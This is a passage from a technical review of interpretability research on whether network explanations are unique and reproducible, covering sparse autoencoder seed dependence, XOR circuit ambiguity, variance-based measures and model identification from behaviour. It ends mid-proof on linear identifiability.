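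Do and colleagues also found a way to get sparse wiring without an evolved network to copy. They compare the images of all the neurons in a layer, and when two images are very similar, they remove one of the two neurons at random. They then train the remaining network further and repeat. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining patterns were more clearly symmetric. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so the effect depends on which connections remain, not just how many.

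To measure the difference, the researchers changed each nonzero weight by a fixed amount and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the model answered yes. The three standard methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple. Similarity-based pruning scored above 0 on all three, but as low as 0.05 for the skull with the weakest optimiser. When the researchers added or removed up to three layers, the score for each picture peaked at a particular depth and fell with fewer or more layers.

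The score is a rough measure. A weight passes if changing it has no visible effect, even if it controls nothing meaningful. The score also depends on the size of the weights. A neuron that passes on its input unchanged, or a ReLU neuron, can be rescaled without altering the picture, but the same fixed change to a weight then has a different effect. Still, the experiments show that gradient descent can reach solutions other than the fractured one, and that architecture influences which one it finds.

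### Rewarding compressible activations

In *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues tried changing the training objective instead. Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull study. Their method adds a second network, a small autoencoder called a *unified factored organizer*. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, so it succeeds only if the input has enough regular structure to be compressed.

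In one version of the method, the autoencoder receives the image of a single hidden neuron and has to reconstruct all 65,536 pixels from two numbers. The main network then minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the reward for compressible activations. The researchers first rescale each neuron's activations to the same mean and variance, so that the network can't reduce the error just by making them smaller. They also update the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best, 25% of them in this version. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular patterns instead of putting pressure on the main network to change them. A second version compresses the activations of a whole layer for one input at a time.

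Both versions produced butterfly networks with more symmetric hidden patterns than ordinary training did. The results varied with the seed, and both of the networks shown draw the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network, so the pictures being compared are not quite equally good. The network from the first version has more regular patterns, but it also has many nearly identical neurons, so it doesn't express each piece of information only once, as an ideal unified representation would.

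### Faster grokking

To test whether the method also affects learning, Sheppard and colleagues used *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later. Their task was division modulo 97, where, for example, 1/2 = 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. In one ordinary run, training accuracy passed 99% within 1,000 steps, while test accuracy stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

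The change is less sudden inside the network. Regular patterns in the activations are faintly visible well before accuracy rises, so the researchers thought an autoencoder might detect and strengthen them. They applied it either to ordinary neurons or to attention weights. The table gives the median number of steps to 99% accuracy on the held-out problems, with the number of successful runs out of eight in brackets.

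| What the autoencoder compresses | With weight decay | With weight decay, autoencoder left untrained | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 (7) | 92,000 (8) | no median (1) |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 (8) | no median (1) | 11,000 (6) |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 (8) | 41,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |
| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 (8) | 33,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
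| Nothing (no autoencoder) | 98,000 (8) | – | 1,255,000 (8) |

With weight decay, the best setting reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 8,000. Without weight decay, the same kind of autoencoder gave an even larger speedup over ordinary training, but two of its eight runs failed to generalise within four million steps. Compressing single neurons without weight decay failed in seven of eight runs. With weight decay, seven of eight runs failed to generalise within 150,000 steps when an untrained autoencoder compressed single attention weights.

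Some of the improvement doesn't depend on learning what regular activations look like. An autoencoder with untrained, random weights still reduced the median to 33,000 steps when it compressed a layer's attention weights. It may help by limiting how many ways the activations can differ between problems. Updating the autoencoder on all activations, rather than only the best-reconstructed ones, was slower in every case, with medians from 38,000 to 79,000 steps.

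The size of the speed-up also depends on how the comparison was set up. Sheppard and colleagues chose a weight decay that made ordinary training take about 100,000 steps, and they tuned the autoencoder settings by trial and error. They counted training steps rather than computing time, although each step takes more computation when it also runs and trains a second network.

Every run without an autoencoder eventually generalised, so the autoencoder's benefit was speed rather than final accuracy. This supports the idea that pressure on representations can change how quickly a network finds a general solution. A closer test of the original hypothesis would take two networks that already solve the same problems equally well, one trained with the autoencoder and one without, and compare how easily they learn something new.

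Applying the method to language models will require changes. The fastest version needs a fixed place in the autoencoder's input for every possible problem, which is practical for 9,312 divisions but not for sentences. Compressing one layer at a time avoids this requirement, but Sheppard and colleagues have tested it only on small networks and fixed-length inputs.

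## Sparse autoencoders: different feature lists from the same model

The earlier cases compared different networks, or one network at different times. Here the network stays fixed, so a given text always produces the same activations. Researchers retrain only the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network they use to interpret those activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers hope it can separate features that share neurons because of superposition.

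### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be an activation vector with d numbers. The autoencoder first computes the strengths z of F features, then uses them to rebuild the vector:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

F is usually much larger than d. For the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, d is 768 and F might be 16,384. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and allows no negative ones. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, scaled to length 1. Training minimises

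‖h − ĥ‖² + α·R(z)

where R(z) is a penalty that keeps most features inactive. In the oldest version, σ is ReLU and R is the sum of the strengths, known as an L1 penalty. In the TopK version, σ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no penalty. Afterwards, people or language models read the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it.

Suppose some activations lie in a plane, and the autoencoder has two features for that plane. Feature list A has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and feature list B has (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

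| Activation | Strengths with list A | Strengths with list B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 2.2 and 0.4 |
| (1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 |
| (1, 4) | 1 and 4 | 3.8 and 1.6 |

Both lists rebuild all three activations exactly with two active features, and in both the strengths add up to 12. But the first feature in list A has the same strength for every input, while both features in list B vary in strength. The direction (0, 1) has a fairly close counterpart in list B, with a cosine of 0.8, but (1, 0) does not, since its best cosine is 0.6.

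A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 does not favour either list. An L1 penalty would favour a third list, with directions along (1, 2) and (1, 4), because its strengths add up to only 9.5. Penalising total strength can therefore distinguish between lists when limiting the number of active features does not.

### Retraining with another seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, Pythia's training text, in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights.

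The order of a feature list is arbitrary, so they matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one list with a different feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature activates, and once for the decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

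By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30%. Paulo and Belrose also found that features depended on the seed in GPT-2 and SmolLM, and on a second dataset. Overlap fell when they gave the autoencoder more features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training.

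Training more autoencoders with different seeds recovers some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline in this share better than one that falls to zero, but nine runs are too few to show the share's eventual value.

A feature with a clear label in one autoencoder may be missing from another. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Predictions of where it would activate, based on its label, scored 0.865 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. The feature it was matched with in the other autoencoder had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to short strings inside longer words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a researcher with only one autoencoder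 could not have told from this feature's label that it was missing from the other.

Similar overall scores don't show that two autoencoders learned similar features either. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on three layers of GPT-2 with two seeds, which also changed the sample of training text. They measured how many features were active and how much GPT-2's prediction error rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Both scores barely changed with the seed, for standard autoencoders and for an end-to-end version that learns to preserve GPT-2's output probabilities instead of its activations. Yet the standard autoencoders found similar features with both seeds, while the end-to-end ones found quite different features.

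Their standard autoencoders used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which probably explains why they agreed with each other more than most of Paulo and Belrose's did. When Paulo and Belrose compared architectures on GPT-2, the autoencoders with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than the TopK ones.

### Each feature's chance of reappearing

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably each feature reappears across training runs, which an overlap percentage does not show. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, changing only the starting weights. They took one autoencoder as a reference and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. They divided that count by 95 to estimate the feature's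 chance of reappearing.

They call a feature *stable* if this chance is at least 95% and *unstable* if it is at most 5%. About half the features were stable and a tenth unstable. The average chance was about 75%, compared with 42% in Paulo and Belrose. It is higher partly because the encoder vectors did not have to match, but the model, the kind of layer and the number of features also differed. The pairing method matters little, since one-to-one matching gave almost the same results.

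The table compares architectures on the same layer. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one list to work with several values of k.

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
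| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The L1 penalty nearly eliminates unstable features but makes reconstructions less accurate. JumpReLU, however, can match TopK's accuracy with a third as many unstable features, although it needs 93 active features instead of 80. More training helps, but even with 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable.

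### What the unstable features contribute

To find out how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage, so stable features carry most of the signal that GPT-2 uses to predict the next token.

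The labels differ as well. Typical unstable features respond to words that start with "Tor" or "wr", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or to phrases such as "as described above". The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

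Unstable features can still be useful, because a feature with a small average effect may have a large effect on the few texts that contain a rare word fragment. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new autoencoders from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these autoencoders explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. But during that training some features moved to directions less likely to reappear, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

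### The same subspace, divided differently

In the example, lists A and B contain different directions but cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one autoencoder, which rarely reappear individually in other runs, occupied fewer dimensions than an equally large set of stable features, roughly 500 of the 768 compared with 620. Unstable features from different runs also occupied nearly the same region, since the main dimensions of one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main dimensions did.

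That region is large, however, so some of the overlap is unavoidable. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture about 65% of the variance of random directions. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions, which worked almost as well on a different run as on its training run.

To test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. However, the subspaces that different runs found for these 20 were much more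 alike than chance would predict.

So an autoencoder can locate the right region and still fail to find the true features inside it. The researchers partly recovered the 20 true directions by subtracting the well-recovered features from each activation and clustering what remained. But they had to know in advance how many directions there were, and nobody knows that for a language model. They also do not claim that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

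### Useful decompositions or true features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a feature list is a practical way to divide up activation space, and that researchers should not treat it as a complete inventory of what the model uses. In their view, researchers can divide the space into categories as finely as their purposes require. The opposing view is that a model has a definite set of features and that better methods will find it. The disagreement matters for safety because some researchers hope to check every feature in a model to establish, for example, that it will never lie. Checking one list is much less reassuring if another seed would have produced different features.

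Disagreement between seeds doesn't show that a feature isn't real, because the 20 features in the artificial plane were real and the autoencoders still disagreed about them. Agreement doesn't show that a feature is real either, because all 96 autoencoders for GPT-2 had the same size, k and training text, and may share features that result from those choices. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work by Leask and colleagues, who found that features change with the length of the list.

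Feature lists would be evidence of true features if they converged across seeds, list lengths and training objectives as methods improved, without losing accuracy. The features should also predict the effects of interventions on the model better than rival lists do. Some evidence supports the view that true features exist. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the stable features almost disappeared, although many of the remaining features still received convincing labels. The stable features of the trained model therefore reflect something it learned.

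The case for treating these lists as useful decompositions would be stronger if very different lists still reconstructed activations and predicted interventions equally well, even with better training. Paulo and Belrose report that lists diverge as they get longer, but newer results are mixed. When Gerasimov and colleagues made the list four times as long, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% in one GPT-2 layer and rose from 6% to 47% in one Pythia layer.

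The answer may differ between parts of the same model. In the modular-addition networks, it is a definite fact that the numbers lie on a circle. But any two perpendicular axes describe the circle equally well, so it makes little sense to ask which pair is the true one. A later section covers tests in which researchers knew the right interpretation in advance.

### Fixing the list before training

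Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) cite seed dependence as one reason to distrust sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they write the list of concepts first and train a language model to use it, rather than searching for features after training.

To make the list, they had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, including a small number for tone, demographic references and safety-related content. A second model then labelled the training text with these concepts.

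Their language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights. Just before it predicts a word, it splits its last hidden vector into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The part k̂ is a weighted sum of learned vectors for the named concepts, and û is a similar sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the final step is linear, each possible word's score is exactly the sum of these parts' contributions.

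The parts would add up exactly for any set of concept vectors, even random ones, because the residual ε is defined as the remainder. The explanation is informative only because training pushes the model to make the named concepts match the labels, and randomly drops the residual so that the model relies little on it.

After its main training, Steerling-8B got 88% of its word scores from concepts, measured by the size of the contributions. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much of a prediction a person could interpret using the named ones. A language model rated how well each named concept's most strongly promoted words fitted its name, and the average was 3.8 out of 5. Adding a concept's vector during generation made Steerling-8B write about that concept. On a combined score for relevance and fluency, this did about as well as asking for the concept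 in a prompt had done at an earlier stage of training.

The restriction seems to reduce performance, but the amount is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the gap is not all due to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models trained with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant as the models grew. The layer makes up about 4% of the weights in the 8-billion-weight model, compared with 89% in a model with 10 million weights. Removing the residual would have made concepts account for the whole prediction, but they kept it because performance fell too much without it in a smaller trial.

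Labelling more than a trillion tokens is also expensive, and the list reflects choices such as which documents to sample and how finely to group the tags. For example, 38 per cent of the concepts belong to science because of the texts in the sample. These choices can at least be inspected, unlike those determined by a random seed.

Two copies of Steerling-8B trained with different seeds would share the same 33,732 concept names, but each would learn its own vectors for them and its own unnamed concepts. Testing how much the shared names make the copies agree would require training the model twice and checking whether both copies attribute the same predictions to the same concepts.

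## Tests in which the right interpretation was known in advance

Nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's list against, so researchers have tested methods of interpretation on systems whose workings they already know or can search completely. One group listed the possible explanations of a tiny network, another trained networks to compute features it had chosen, and a third tried to identify a vision model from simulated choices. Standard methods gave ambiguous or misleading answers in all three cases, though for different reasons.

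### Listing the explanations of an XOR network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They looked for explanations that consist of an algorithm, here a combination of logic gates, and the location in the network where each step happens. Researchers usually search for either the algorithm or the locations first, and then for the other.

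In *where-then-what*, researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that still gives the right answers after they remove everything else. They then choose a threshold for each neuron, count activity above it as 1 and below it as 0, and look for a logic gate that fits the result.

*What-then-where* starts with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" for XOR, and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test whether a neuron holds "at least one", researchers run the network on (0, 1) and record the neuron's activity. They then run it on (0, 0) with the recorded activity inserted. The output should change from 0 to 1 according to the algorithm. The *intervention interchange accuracy* is the share of all such pairs of inputs, 16 for XOR, on which the network and the algorithm agree.

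In this network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 536 consistent gate labellings, for a total of 45,543. For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 labellings. For that network, they tried all 56 XOR formulas with up to three levels of gates, and four matched.

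### How one circuit gets 24 explanations

Méloux and colleagues print all 24 labellings of one circuit from the second network, which has two neurons in each hidden layer. Both first-layer neurons are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. A gate has only two values, so the threshold must merge the middle level with one of the others. One neuron is then labelled "not both" and the other "neither", or the reverse. Either way, the second layer can be read in three ways.

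| First neuron is 1 when | Second neuron is 1 when | Output is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| the inputs are equal | the inputs are not both 1 | the first neuron is 0 |
| the inputs are equal | the inputs differ | the second neuron is 1 |
| both inputs are 1 | the inputs differ | the second neuron is 1 |

That makes six readings. The other 18 labellings differ from these only in how a gate would respond to combinations of signals that never occur. For example, no input makes "neither" true and "not both" false, so a gate that receives these two signals could be an OR gate or a copy of "not both". The method produces six readings because it allows only two values per neuron. A description with three levels per hidden neuron would cover all six.

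The four matching formulas are also similar to one another. Two differ only in where the negations go, and the other two add a redundant check. It was therefore fairly clear which algorithm this network used, but not where, since either of two neurons could serve as "at least one".

So the totals overstate the number of distinct explanations, but more than one remains. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

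More data would not have solved this problem, because XOR has only four inputs and the researchers tested them all. The criteria are too permissive. The question is also incomplete until we specify which differences between algorithms count, as in the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms.

### When two interpretations count as the same

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

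Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of each of two networks by changing parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. Using a linear measure of similarity, they then check how often a network's representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. If the two networks share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score is 0.5 if it happens 75% of the time and 0 if it always happens.

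The score was tested on networks whose algorithms had been written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and checked the result, and two used counting to detect duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 variants, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were, averaging 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

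Sun and Toneva then compared language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

Researchers can use the method to show that two networks share an interpretation without identifying it, so they could study a small model in place of a large one. But to make variants of a trained model, they must already know which parts matter, and Méloux and colleagues showed that many circuits can pass the test for that. Sun and Toneva's mathematical guarantees also weaken when the same interpretation can be implemented in very different ways.

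### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own result, that an explanation may only need to predict or control a network's behaviour, in which case it doesn't matter that other explanations do so equally well. This is convincing for the 18 extra labellings, which make the same predictions for every possible input. It is less convincing for circuits, because someone who wants to disable an ability needs to know whether another circuit could still provide it.

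In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object that an explanation that works in one set of tests may fail in others. They cite readouts built on sparse-autoencoder features that failed when the data changed. They argue that researchers should state what quantity they are measuring and which rival explanations their evidence cannot rule out. They sort claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using a language model that refuses harmful requests as their example.

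| Level | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A readout from this layer predicts refusals. | records of activations and refusals |
| Intervention | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses. | an experiment that changes the activations |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this prompt, but would have refused it after a certain change. | an account of the computation that states what stays fixed |

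Evidence from one level does not support claims at a higher level, and an intervention does not show that a mechanism is the only one. In the XOR network, all 85 circuits can compute XOR, so it is not justified to call any one of them "the circuit that computes XOR".

Counterfactual claims seem easier to test on networks than on people, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with changed activations, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient in two ways at the same moment. Claims that involve concepts are harder to test. For example, testing "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" requires knowing which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

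Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without intending a causal claim.

How precisely a representation must be known depends on how the explanation will be used. According to Joshi and colleagues, sorting inputs into two classes requires knowing the representation only up to an affine change (an invertible linear map plus a shift), but editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires finding the individual element that holds it.

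### Features that are computed equally well but take up unequal space

In the XOR experiments, too many explanations passed, but a method can also miss something that a network certainly computes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to give the value of a single input (the easy feature), and the other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). After training, the network got both right on new lists.

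The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained, by predicting every neuron's activity from that feature's value alone. The easy feature explained over 50% of the total variance and the hard one about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

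Looking only at the largest patterns in the activity can be seriously misleading. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature didn't rise above chance until they kept at least four components.

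Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn easy features first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

The rest comes from the number of ways a network can represent a hard feature. The two hand-built XOR networks are a small example. The XOR answer explains 33% of the hidden variance in the difference network but only 9% in the counting network. The remaining variance distinguishes inputs with the same answer, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the counting network.

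To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues gave each of the 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs its own label and measured how much variance the labels explained together. The labels capture any function of those inputs, whatever intermediate steps the network uses. The gap remained large when the network learned both features at once, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first. The order of learning and the variety of representation therefore seem to explain most of the gap together.

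Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. This may be partly arithmetic. If both features change the activity by the same amount, the rarer one produces 36% as much variance, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In transformers that report several features in sequence, those reported earlier usually explained more variance just before the output.

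Networks do not always represent easy features more strongly than hard ones. ResNet image classifiers represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although they learned colour faster. The simple networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly when they were trained with moderate dropout and the common optimiser Adam.

### Why variance is a poor measure of a feature's role

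Suppose a hidden layer has one neuron for each of two independent features, each present half the time. The first neuron's activity is 3 when the easy feature is present, the second neuron's is 1 when the hard feature is present, and each is otherwise 0. The easy feature accounts for 90% of the layer's variance and the hard feature for 10%. The output weights are 1/3 and 1, so the outputs are equally accurate for both features. Dividing the first neuron's activity by 9 and multiplying its output weight by 9 reverses the shares of variance but leaves the outputs unchanged.

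An experiment confirmed that the hard feature mattered to the network's answers despite its small share. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could reverse the network's answers about either feature without affecting its answers about the other, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change than for the other feature.

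A feature's low variance can still affect later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the network's representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature. Variance is therefore better evidence of which features a new classifier will use than of which features the network computes.

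Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. When compared using RSA, a network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy features of the same inputs.

Sparse autoencoders may be affected too, because their training minimises squared error. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder that ignored the hard feature would still capture 90% of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. This problem is separate from the dependence on seeds, since every run could miss the same feature.

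Causal experiments help only if researchers find the right features to change. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose these features with the same variance-based methods, so they can prove that one feature matters and still miss others. Ignoring variance would not work either, because only two dimensions of the layer studied in the paper affect the outputs. Lampinen and colleagues recommend cataloguing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which parts the known features don't explain. In the example network, the easy feature leaves one entire output unexplained.

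Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case from cryptography, *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is encrypted, so a linear readout would find nothing recognisable even though the calculation is correct. Such calculations are usually too slow for practical use, and they suggest that such limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

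The fault in these experiments lies with the measure, variance explained, because the data were sufficient and the researchers knew exactly which features to look for. People often use variance explained to infer what a network computes, but it only shows what drives most of the activity.

### Identifying a vision model from its choices

Researchers also use representations to decide which artificial network is most like a person. They often fit a linear transformation of each network's representations to human judgments and prefer the network that best predicts new judgments. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this procedure on simulated judgments, so they knew which network had produced them.

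Their starting point was a collection of about 4.7 million human choices. In each trial, a person saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. To predict these choices, Avitan and Golan took the matrix X of a network's activations for 1,854 photographs and multiplied it by a fitted matrix W. The similarities between photographs are then the entries of

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

The predicted chance that a person picks photograph a from a, b and c depends on how similar the other two are:

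exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

The number T sets how random the choices are. Suppose a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a car. With T = 1, the model picks the car 79% of the time.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to the human choices. They set T so that each network's choices were about as variable as people's. The majority human choice predicts another person's answer 67.8% of the time. One network then generated choices for new sets of three photographs. The researchers refitted all 20 networks from scratch, including the one that generated the choices, and had each predict choices about photographs not used for fitting. If the procedure works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best. The researchers repeated this 600 times for each amount of data.

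Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time. The procedure identified the right network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 1.6 million and even 4.2 million.

### Better predictions, worse identification

For a network with 1,024 neurons in its last layer, the fitted matrix W has more than a million entries, which gives the procedure a great deal of freedom. The table shows how accurately the 20 networks predicted the real human choices with different amounts of fitting.

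| Fitting | Average accuracy | Worst and best network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.2% | 36.9% and 53.7% |
| rescale each neuron separately | 49.4% | 39.9% and 55.8% |
| any linear transformation | 55.5% | 50.7% and 59.6% |

More fitting improved the predictions, but in the simulations it also made the right network harder to identify. The networks' similarity matrices typically had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with one another before fitting and were much more alike afterwards. Linear predictivity had a related weakness in the solvable linear networks, where a layer that kept the whole input could predict any other layer.

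The errors were also systematic. A version of CLIP was often the best predictor of choices that another network had generated. For four of the 20 networks, an average of more than one competitor predicted the network's choices better than the network itself did. Networks whose similarities had changed most during the original fit to human choices were harder to identify, probably because the fitting procedure penalises large departures from a network's original representation. A network that changed a lot has to relearn that change from limited data, while CLIP, which had changed least, starts closer to the target.

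Reducing every network to 500 dimensions did not help, so unequal numbers of neurons were not the cause. Adding ten more networks lowered the success rate to about 70%. Even the broader choice between two options, convolutional or transformer, was correct only 70% of the time.

Too little data partly explains the failure in small experiments, since more choices clearly helped. But success levelled off below 80%, so the measure must also be at fault. Avitan and Golan suggest restricting the transformation and choosing photographs on which the networks disagree, instead of only collecting more random choices. They tested only behaviour, so the problem could be more or less severe for brain recordings.

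Real studies have a further difficulty. In the simulations, the right answer was always among the candidates, but when researchers compare networks with people, none of the candidates is the human visual system. They can therefore find only which network resembles it most closely in the respects they measured.

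## When equal predictions fix an embedding up to a linear transformation

Avitan and Golan allowed each vision network's representation to change by any linear transformation, and this made different networks hard to tell apart. For a large family of models, a linear transformation is also the only way two embeddings can differ when the models' predictions agree completely. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for models that score each possible answer y to an input x by the dot product of two learned vectors. The vector f(x) is the input's embedding, usually the last hidden layer, and g(y) is a vector for the answer. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

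p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far, y is the next token, and g(y) comes from a table with one vector per token. Many image classifiers have the same form, with one vector per class.

### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have M-dimensional embeddings and give the same probability to every answer for every input. Choose a reference answer y₀. In the ratio p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) the sums cancel, and its logarithm is the difference between the two scores. Equal probabilities therefore mean equal score differences:

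f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Now write this equation for M different answers. Let the columns of a matrix L be the M difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀), and build L′ from the second model in the same way. The M equations become

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

If L is invertible, multiplying both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ gives

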